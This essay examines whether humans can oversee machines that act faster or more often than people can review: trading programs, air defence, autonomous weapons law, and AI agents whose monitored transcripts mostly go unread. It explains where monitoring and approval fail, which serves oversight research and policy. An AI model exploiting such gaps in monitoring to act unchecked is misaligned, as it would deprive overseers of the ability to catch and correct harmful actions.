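# Human oversight of machines that decide faster than people can react

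## How speed and volume defeat human control

Human oversight of a machine means that people monitor its behaviour and can change it. For most of the history of automation this took little thought, because an operator stood near the machine and had time to reach the switch. Some machines, such as trading programs and parts of air-defence systems, now finish an action before anyone can notice, understand and respond. Software agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks such as writing code or sending messages, act so often that nobody can check every action, though a person could check any one of them. People who study such machines disagree about whether control should apply to each action or to the rules and limits within which the machine acts.

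In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* on 6 May 1960, Wiener (1960) disputed the assumption that people can always interfere with a machine they built. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He granted that people can perhaps, in principle, come to understand any machine they make. But understanding takes time, and the machine may have finished its task long before anyone understands how it did so, which is too late for criticism to matter. The argument applies even to a machine that is no cleverer than its maker, as long as it is faster. Wiener compared the situation to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees.

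Wiener added that control also depends on information. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but cannot stand because he has no sense of where his limbs are. An operator with a working off switch can similarly lack the information he needs to use it. If the machine handles its data faster than people can follow, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His most useful example involves a slow process. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, and unsaleable bottles pile up faster than news of the problem reaches him. By the time he learns that he should have stopped production, he is six months too late and goes bankrupt.

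Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt should first make sure the purpose they give it is the one they really want. People then have to make their decision before the machine acts instead of at the moment it acts.

### The speed condition and the volume condition

Wiener gave no figures, but two inequalities capture most of what he was worried about.

The speed condition concerns a single act. Response time is the time people need to notice an event, understand it, decide, and make the decision take effect. Time to harm runs from the first detectable sign of a wrong act to damage that nobody can undo. A person can control the act only if

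response time < time to harm.

At 30 metres a second, about 108 kilometres an hour, the driver of Wiener's car covers 45 metres during a 1.5-second reaction time, before braking begins. If the wall comes into view at 40 metres, the driver hits it at full speed, however good the brakes are. If it comes into view at 100 metres, the car still hits it at about 11 metres a second, because hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 64 metres, for a total of 109. The deadline for intervening is therefore the last moment at which it can still work, well before the crash.

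How much time people have to prevent harm depends on whether they can reverse the machine's action, as well as on how fast the machine runs. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of bank fraud, which banks sometimes discover early enough to reverse the transaction. A bank can therefore have hours to respond to a transfer that takes a fraction of a second, while people have almost no time to respond when an agent posts a password on a public website.

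The volume condition concerns the whole stream of acts. In any working hour,

acts per hour × review time per act ≤ the reviewers' available hours.

An agent that acts every 10 seconds performs 360 actions an hour, or 2,880 in an eight-hour day. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take 24 hours, so a single agent would need three reviewers working without a break. Thirty seconds is plenty for a request to list the files in a folder but far too short for a change to a payment system. At five minutes a review, the same agent would need thirty reviewers.

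A team with enough hours to meet the volume condition on average can still respond too late, because acts arrive in bursts and a queue forms. In the simplest textbook model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and reviews that average 30 seconds, an act waits an average of 30 seconds when the reviewer is busy half the time, and four and a half minutes when the reviewer is busy 90 per cent of the time. If the machine carries on while its acts are in the queue, that wait adds to the response time.

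*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, argues that human review makes sense only when the time available for a decision is longer than a competent reviewer needs. When it is shorter, the action belongs in an "envelope", a set of bounds within which the machine acts alone, rather than in a review queue. The paper proposes that operators compare median review time with the time available, and track the length of the queue, so that they can see when review is failing.

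At the companies that build the most capable models, AI agents already do far more than people can review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles what those companies have disclosed about the agents they use internally. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that about 30,000 agents are working on research and engineering at any one time. Its automated monitors, which check other machines' actions and block them or raise an alarm, flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful. People read about 50 of these. Only one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, so people read roughly one transcript in a million, or fewer.

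A rich company could hire enough people to read every flagged transcript, but not enough to read every transcript. If a transcript takes five minutes to read (a guess, and probably a low one for long coding sessions), reading the flagged ones would take about 8,300 hours a week, or about 210 full-time people. Reading every transcript, flagged or not, would take between 100,000 and 200,000 people. These estimates rely on the companies' own figures, and Pistillo and colleagues complain that each firm discloses voluntarily and by its own metrics. Even if the estimates were ten times too high, reading every transcript would still be impractical.

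### Human times and machine times

How fast people react depends heavily on what they have to do. Pressing a button when an expected light comes on is close to a reflex, but making sense of an alarm that nobody has seen before means investigating the problem under stress. The values below are approximate, and the missile times are simply distance divided by speed.

| Event | Approximate time |
|---|---|
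| Person presses a button at an expected signal | 0.25 seconds |
| Driver starts to brake for an unexpected obstacle | 1.5 seconds |
| Airline crew recognises the loss of both engines and chooses a course (the allowance US investigators made after the 2009 Hudson River ditching) | 35 seconds |
| Operators diagnose an unfamiliar alarm in an industrial plant | minutes, sometimes hours |
| Trading program responds to a price change | millionths to thousandths of a second |
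| Low-flying missile covers 25 kilometres to a ship at 300 metres a second | 80 seconds |
| The same at 850 metres a second | 30 seconds |
| Software agent takes one step | seconds |

Delays of hours, as in the fourth row, do happen. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the staff took more than two hours to recognise that a relief valve had stuck open and to block the leak. They had many alarms and a valve that could stop the loss of coolant but, almost exactly as in Wiener's ataxia, they lacked a correct picture of the plant's condition.

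In high-frequency trading, computer programs react to market prices in tiny fractions of a second, often hold what they buy for only moments, and earn a very small margin on each of an enormous number of trades. A program that responds in 10 microseconds could respond 25,000 times in the quarter of a second that a simple human reaction takes. Training and better screens can't close that gap, so it is impractical for a person to approve each order. Damage from a long run of orders can build up more slowly, however. On 6 May 2010, for example, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. A person may therefore have time to halt trading even when they can't react quickly enough to stop an individual trade.

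Air defence is much closer to the limit of human control. Eighty seconds is plenty of time for a trained operator to confirm what the screen shows, even though tracking the target and the interceptor's own flight use up some of it. But an operator who suspects that the screen is wrong has to diagnose the problem, which takes minutes rather than seconds, as the table shows. Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 under that sort of pressure.

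Software agents take the longest per step of these machines. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study written for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model in a loop that plans, acts on its surroundings through tools, observes the result and repeats. Each pass through the loop takes enough computation that a person can often read along. But the consequential step within a pass can be much faster. Once the model has produced a command to delete a database, the computer can carry it out in well under a second. Volume is therefore usually the first problem with agents, while speed is a problem at particular moments that are hard to identify in advance.

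### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe a person's place in an automated process relative to its loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a watching person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an individual act, though people may have set limits on it beforehand and may read the record afterwards.

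Speed and volume affect each arrangement differently. A machine that waits for approval cannot do harm by acting too soon, but it takes longer to act. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic report that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. For a coding task this delay costs money, which gives a company under competitive pressure a strong reason to remove the person. For a ship under attack the delay is itself dangerous, because the missile keeps approaching while the operator thinks. Volume remains a problem in both cases because every action still joins the queue for approval.

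A person on the loop, who monitors a system without approving each decision, avoids delaying it but must react in time. Manheim and Homewood say that such supervision works only when the person understands the system and can step in before harm occurs. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, expresses doubt that emergency kill switches and rollbacks will be effective for many agents, particularly those that work in novel situations or take irreversible actions. It also concedes that close oversight can remove the reason for buying an autonomous agent.

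None of these labels shows whether the person has real influence. A clerk who approves every request within a second is still in the loop, for example. The phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, is meant to capture that difference. Definitions vary, but the core requirement is a person who has the information, time, understanding and power to change the outcome, and who can answer for it. By that test, a supervisor who has ten seconds to make a judgement that takes two minutes doesn't have meaningful control, even if they are formally in charge.

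### What a supervisor needs besides time

Meeting both inequalities is necessary for control of single acts, and it is nowhere near sufficient. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked what has to be true of a person whose job is to reduce the risks of an AI system. Their team included computer scientists, lawyers and psychologists, and they arrived at four conditions:

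- Causal power: the person can actually change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives only a pretence of choice.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk and when to take it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can destroy this, and so can work so dull that a normal mind wanders.
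- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk and has no conflicting interest.

On their account, the first three together make the person morally responsible for the outcome. So an organisation that puts someone in charge of a machine too fast to follow has nobody there it can fairly blame when things go wrong. That seems right, and it is a good reason to distrust the habit of naming a responsible human as a safeguard.

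Speed and volume affect these conditions differently. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure mainly as a threat to epistemic access, since a person with a few seconds to answer a warning may not understand it. In extreme cases it also removes causal power, because the chance to override passes before the person can act. In one of their examples, a supervisor sees a factory robot milliseconds away from injuring a worker and hits the stop button by reflex, and they count this as a self-controlled decision. That may be right, but a simple reaction takes about 250 milliseconds, so in most versions of this example the supervisor would lack the causal power to prevent the injury.

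A person who must approve a large volume of mostly harmless acts gradually stops examining them, an effect known as approval fatigue. A closely related effect is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is most likely with systems that perform well. Because such systems rarely fail, supervisors can reasonably turn their attention elsewhere, so making a machine more reliable can make its supervisor less likely to catch the failures that still occur.

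The four conditions come from conceptual analysis. They set no threshold for how much knowledge or power is enough, and the paper treats effectiveness as a matter of degree that varies with the setting. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a similar list. It holds that reviewers need usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and the authority and practical means to change the outcome, and it calls approval largely formal without them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* offers more that an auditor could check. It proposes planting known faults in the stream and recording how many the reviewers catch, and timing how long a halt takes in drills. An operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero isn't reviewing its decisions.

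### From single acts to policies

Everything so far concerns action-level oversight, in which a person approves, rejects or can veto each act. The alternative is policy-level oversight, in which people set in advance the rules, permissions and limits within which the machine acts without asking. A limit is a fixed bound on what the machine may do, such as the area it works in, the rate at which it acts, the money it can risk or the hours it may run. An automatic halt stops activity when a preset condition is met, without a human decision. Stock exchanges call theirs circuit breakers.

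Policy-level oversight seems to avoid the problems of both speed and volume. The time it takes to write a rule doesn't depend on how fast the machine will later run, and one rule can cover a million actions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accordingly says that people don't have to review every action by hand. Automated checks and limited permissions can keep the machine's activity within what people can assess and leave them free to focus on more consequential decisions.

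Manheim and Homewood divide the subject differently, by separating control from oversight. In their terms, control happens before or during operation, works through technical or operational means, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens at the level of management and policy, or after the event, and mostly serves to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid the next one. A spending cap coded into an agent is control in this sense, while the board's demand for a cap and its later review of the accounts are oversight. Policy-level oversight as defined above includes both the cap and the demand for it.

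Detecting a problem does not stop it, so oversight meant to prevent harm must eventually trigger some form of control. A company can have excellent logs, diligent auditors and a reporting line to the board, and still have a machine that no one can stop in time. Manheim and Homewood list this speed mismatch, where harm occurs before a person can understand and react, among the main ways supervision fails. Their paper reviews concepts and literature and reports no measured times, so it establishes that the failure is possible but not how often it occurs.

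Manheim and Homewood also explain why preset limits work so well in some machines. A car's fuel-injection system operates far too quickly for human supervision, but this is acceptable because its engineers know the system, can describe the situations it will meet, and build the bounds into the device. Automatic flight guidance is a mixed case, with specified altitudes, speeds and weather conditions for its use and a crew that monitors it throughout. The approach depends on a known system and sufficient feedback from it. When the surroundings change, or when nobody has confined what the machine may do, the designers can't write bounds that they have reason to trust. A general-purpose software agent on the open internet is an extreme example of both problems. Manheim and Homewood accept that meaningful supervision may be impossible for some systems, and they leave it to the developer to argue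 that the chosen method is good enough for the risk.

AI researchers had put a question of this kind on their agenda a decade earlier. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), first published in *AI Magazine* in 2015, accompanied an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. The paper divides the work of making AI robust into four problems. Verification means checking whether the builders met the specification, and validity means checking whether the specification was the right one. Security concerns manipulation by outsiders. Control concerns the question "can I fix it?" when the builders got something wrong and the system is already running.

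For vehicles and weapons, they thought it might be desirable to keep a human in the loop, on the loop or under "some other protocol", and they left the definition of meaningful human control as an open problem. They also asked how to apply human judgement efficiently to the highest-value decisions. That question concerns the volume condition too, because reviewers' hours are limited and need to go to the decisions that matter most. It assumes that someone can identify those decisions before the machine acts. At 2,880 acts a day, a person who had to read each one to identify them would use up the hours that the sorting was meant to save.

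## The case for a human decision on each consequential act

A person can tell that firing a missile is consequential without reading through 2,880 acts, because the shot may kill someone and can't be undone. People who defend action-level oversight usually have such acts in mind. They include the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war; Article 36, which wants meaningful human control over each individual attack; and the many governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons.

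In 2021 the ICRC defined autonomous weapons as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, which then fires when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", such as a certain shape, heat pattern or speed. The user doesn't choose the particular target and may not know when or where the weapon will strike. A landmine fits this definition, so the objection also covers weapons that don't use artificial intelligence.

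### Judgement, refusal and blame

The ICRC's main legal argument is that nobody can specify in advance how to judge context. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the ICRC (2026) points out that a person's legal protection depends on conduct and intention, and can change within seconds. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender moves much like one about to shoulder it. France and Belgium read a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a wish to negotiate. A civilian who steals weapons from a base keeps his protection if he wants them for personal gain and loses it if he is helping the enemy, though a camera would record the same theft. Whoever writes the target profile can't list all such cases, so a person has to judge each one as it arises.

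The ICRC's argument that only humans can reliably read context is partly a forecast about technology. Its paper compares no error rates, and frightened soldiers misread surrenders too. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia claims that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm that the law of war is meant to limit. If recognition software became good enough, the argument from context would lose much of its force. The ICRC's other reply, which doesn't depend on accuracy, is that the law addresses some of its duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and only people can owe a duty.

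Irreversibility is a separate reason for requiring a human decision. No one can remedy a killing the way a bank can return stolen money, so someone able to refuse should make the decision. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. He reasoned that a real first strike would not begin with only five missiles, which he could not have learned from the satellite data. One fortunate case is little evidence of how often operators refuse correctly, and Petrov had minutes rather than seconds. The argument also depends on people sometimes refusing, and researchers have begun to measure how often they do so when software agents ask for approval.

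Accountability is another reason to require a human decision. A court, or the family of someone killed by mistake, needs a person who can explain the decision and answer for it. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots says in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over the weapon.

### Whether an earlier decision is enough

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this worry in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's operator or manufacturer responsible because they could predict and control what it did. A machine that keeps learning while in use follows rules that nobody wrote and that may change. Its makers can't predict its behaviour, so blaming them seems unfair, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody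 is responsible for some of the harm they do.

The responsibility gap Matthias describes doesn't depend on a machine's speed. A slow machine that learns could open one, but a ship's gun that applies fixed rules in milliseconds doesn't, because engineers can work out beforehand what it will do. The law can close part of the gap by making someone pay without proof of fault, as many legal systems do with the owners of dangerous animals. That compensates the victim but doesn't identify anyone who did wrong.

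Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to say when people control a machine closely enough to remain responsible for it. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
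- Tracing: it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person, in design or use, who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition mentions reaction time. Tracing comes from older theories of responsibility, whose standard example is a drunk driver who cannot brake in time for a child in the road. He is still to blame, because he chose to drink and drive when he knew the danger.

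Suppose a ship's gun fires within milliseconds at anything inside two kilometres that approaches faster than 200 metres a second. The captain wants to stop missiles and spare aircraft. When no aircraft are nearby, the rule serves both purposes, so the gun's behaviour tracks the captain's reasons even though nobody approves the shot. If a friendly jet returns at 250 metres a second, the gun fires at it, and its behaviour no longer tracks those reasons. A slower gun with the same rule would make the same mistake.

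Tracing may still find someone to blame. A captain who knew that the gun couldn't tell jets from missiles, and left it on automatic when jets were due back, is responsible because of that earlier choice, as the drunk driver is. If the manufacturer hid the defect, the manufacturer is to blame instead. But if the gun had learned its rule from data, and no reasonable test would have revealed the problem, the result is again Matthias's gap, where no one can fairly be held responsible.

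An earlier decision can therefore be enough for blame, provided that the person understood the machine, could foresee this kind of outcome and was free to leave the machine off. But that person can't take account of anything that happens after the decision. An officer who releases an anti-personnel drone at noon doesn't know that a man will surrender at ten past, and blaming the officer later doesn't protect that man. Tracing blame to the earlier decision identifies someone answerable, but the argument from context still applies unless the machine can recognise the surrender itself.

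### What the rules would require

The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds, though it does not ask for a person to approve every shot. It treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. At that moment the user must judge whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period of use. Nobody could do that for a weapon that roams a city for a week, so the user must accept tight limits. Governments disagree about what counts as an attack, and if a whole mission counted as one, a single decision could cover any number of strikes.

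The treaty the ICRC has proposed since 2021 would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, for instance to places without civilians. It would also require human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, Article 36 welcomed the call for new law and its combination of bans and regulations.

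Governments have worked on a looser version. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should (the draft does not use "must" here) take these measures among others:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
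- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can carry out alone;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

None of these measures requires a person to approve a strike. Most are limits, so even the treaty's supporters rely heavily on what this report calls policy-level oversight.

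Civilian law has gone further towards imposing binding duties. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which excludes military systems, covers "high-risk" systems such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

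Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets the overseer intervene but does not require them to approve each output. If a system acts in milliseconds, a stop button can prevent only later acts, not the one already under way. The article comes closest to requiring approval for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the user acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border work.

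### The treaty talks

Governments are discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one state can block a text. The experts' draft of July 2026 kept much of the earlier wording. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch praised its requirement that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters. But the draft no longer restricted targets to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles, which are always military. It also didn't ban targeting people. The ICRC asked for both in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), but still urged states to negotiate on the draft.

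States weakened the text again before adopting it on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down", and Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. States agreed on the word "control" but disagreed about what it means. Türkiye said, according to a United Nations transcript of the closing session, that the word does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control.

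On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to five for a resolution calling for negotiations. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reported that the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and that China was among nine abstentions. The United States, whose weapons policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding document.

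The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Its members agreed instead to two years of "elaboration" of an international instrument, because some had rejected the word "negotiation", according to Notizie.it's *Armi autonome letali* (2026). The experts will report to a meeting in 2028. They may recommend whether the result should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but states are not obliged to accept one. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. The existing law of war applies to these weapons, but how much human judgement it already requires is still disputed.

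### Approval in name only

A rule that puts a person in charge may do little more than supply someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish makes this objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A "moral crumple zone" is an operator who had little control over a failure but takes the blame for it, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's cases include Three Mile Island, where official accounts put much of the blame on operators who had been given misleading instrument readings.

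The 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona fits the pattern, though not perfectly. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, so she was partly at fault. But Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and left that person to watch a car that usually drove itself without trouble. Sterz and colleagues say this sort of dull work can destroy self-control.

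Defenders of meaningful human control can accept all of this. Under the tracing condition, an operator is responsible only if she understood the system, not merely because she was closest to the machine. If she could not have understood it, investigators should look further up the chain. This reply is philosophically sound, but it gives little protection to an operator whose employer writes the incident report.

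Reports from Gaza raise a different problem, because the people who approved strikes there apparently had the power to refuse. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. Officers reportedly used the time mainly to check that the target was male, though they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

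The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. In December 2024 *The New York Times* reported that Israel had loosened its rules at the start of the war, allowing officers to risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in a strike. That report supports Abraham's broader account of weakened safeguards. The 20-second figure still rests on what unnamed officers told him, and no public inquiry appears to have tested it.

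If the figure is right, the shortage of time was largely a choice. No missile was approaching while the analysts read. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. At an hour each, 185 people working 200 hours a month could finish them in a month. An army could find even that many analysts if it thought the reviews mattered.

The case also reveals a gap in the proposed rules. Because a person approved each target, a tool like Lavender counts as decision support, which the ICRC's paper on autonomous weapons leaves out. The UN draft likewise covers only weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, so a 20-second approval would keep such a system outside the treaty. The draft's measures also set no minimum time or amount of evidence for a human judgement.

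### What the holders concede when there is no time

Some defensive guns open fire only in the last kilometre or two. At 1.5 kilometres, a missile flying at 300 metres a second is five seconds from the ship, and one flying at 850 metres a second is less than two. The ICRC describes the use of such guns, and of similar systems that protect vehicles, as established practice, with a supervisor who can cancel or suspend an attack. It doesn't ask anyone to approve each shot in that time, and its proposed treaty would permit these systems.

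The ICRC makes this concession more because of the target than because of the shortage of time. A missile cannot surrender, and it doesn't become a civilian object, as a bus that carried troops in the morning can by the afternoon. The captain's judgment when activating the gun will therefore probably still be correct when it fires. The ICRC does not extend the concession to weapons that hunt infantry, however fast the battle, because a person's legal status can change before the weapon strikes.

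Supervision adds less to this arrangement than the ICRC's wording suggests. The supervisor can switch the gun off when friendly aircraft are due. She might manage to press a button within five seconds if she expects the signal, but she can't work out in that time that a radar track is false. Her real chance to prevent a wrongful shot comes earlier, when she decides where, when and against what the gun may fire.

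## The case for setting policies and limits in advance

If the captain sets her gun's limits the day before, she can ask the engineers what the radar tends to confuse, check when friendly aircraft are due, consult a lawyer and try the settings in a simulator. Once a missile appears, she has no time for any of this. Defenders of policy-level oversight argue that people think best before the event and should make the important decisions then.

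Commanders have long given instructions in advance for situations they might not be able to direct. Twelve days before the battle of Trafalgar in 1805, Horatio Nelson sent his captains a written plan. In case they lost sight of his signals, he added that no captain could go very wrong by placing his ship alongside an enemy's. A musket ball hit him in the second hour of the fighting, and his captains won the battle without him. Legislators likewise set speed limits for millions of journeys they never see, and a bank's risk manager can set a trading desk's maximum position without staying to watch the trades.

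The comparison is imperfect because Nelson's captains could recognise when an order no longer made sense, while a machine may carry it out anyway. But defenders have a better argument, which applies even to machines that nobody fully understands. A parent who gives a teenager a $50 prepaid card can't predict what the teenager will buy, but knows it will cost at most $50. Matthias worried that nobody can predict the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning. A limit works without that prediction, as long as something outside the machine enforces it. Whoever chose the limit can then answer for the worst outcome it allows.

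Limits also partly avoid the ICRC's objection that nobody can specify in advance how to judge context. A machine can enforce a limit of ten shots just by counting them, though any of the ten could still hit the wrong person.

### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the US military's main policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does, but it does not apply to mines. The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as an official told Breaking Defense when the revision came out.

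Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The military must test each weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and train its operators. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what the officials approved.

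The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review, mainly those that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as Aegis and Patriot do. To qualify, these weapons must target equipment and have an operator supervising them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has passed legislation on notification of these waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

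The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) called for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not require a person to approve each shot. The 2023 revision kept those words, which CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, described as a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of human judgement suits every weapon, kind of warfare or function within a weapon.

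On this view, a commander exercises judgement when she decides to use a weapon and chooses where, for how long and against what. A rule that a human must be in the loop would forbid the automatic guns that US warships have carried since about 1980. An officer could also satisfy this rule without exercising much judgement, by approving a strike after 20 seconds.

Critics have called the phrase vague from the start. Duck of Minerva (2012), a blog on international politics, doubted that it was as clear-cut as the Pentagon wanted it to sound, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify it. The criticism is fair, because an inspector can check whether a weapon stopped at the edge of its permitted area but has no test for whether a level of judgement was appropriate. The directive also calls for "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements without giving a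 number, so its practical force comes from its limits, tests and signatures.

The directive is also under revision. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the new version. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the defence secretary what would protect troops and allies if a hurried update shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the directive's definitions but keeping their structure. These definitions determine which weapons need senior review.

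The military revised its separate doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. It now envisages systems in which AI initiates an action and a person monitors it. According to the new doctrine, the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which is a stronger commitment than the one in Directive 3000.09.

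Rules set in advance also need people to keep checking them, and the Pentagon may not have enough people doing that. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's 300 or more AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. The survey suggests that some weapons could enter service with nobody responsible for noticing that conditions have changed. It doesn't show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09, because the principles come from a separate 2021 memo and some projects were at an early stage.

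### Checks before an order reaches the market

US law requires a check on every order that a trading program sends to a stock exchange, but software makes the check. Before 2010 some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without screening them first. Traders called this "naked access". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, ended it in November 2010 by adopting Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. A broker with access to an exchange must now have controls that reject:

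- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold;
- orders with a price or size outside set bounds, and orders that look like accidental duplicates;
- orders that would break a regulation that applies before entry, such as a restriction on what the customer may trade.

With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so customers cannot loosen them. The broker must also review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. This makes a named person accountable for the system that approves orders, even though nobody at the firm approves them individually.

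The SEC told brokers to choose "appropriate" thresholds rather than setting them itself. The same word causes a lot of trouble in Directive 3000.09, but it is less of a problem in the market because the broker has to turn it into a dollar figure before trading starts, and an inspector can ask how the firm arrived at that figure. A broker who wants a customer's business can still choose a generous threshold. Requiring controls also doesn't guarantee that they work, since the rule already applied when Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012.

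### What each kind of limit can stop

Scope limits set out what a machine may act on and which tools it may use, and they are the only limits that can rule out a kind of act altogether. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes them for programs built from software agents. The developer specifies in advance which agents, tools and data sources make up the program, what each may do, and at which points it must pause for a person. Separate software then checks the agents' interactions against that specification, so safety doesn't depend on the agents keeping to it themselves. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype of the core mechanisms, which shows that the design can run but not how much harm it would prevent.

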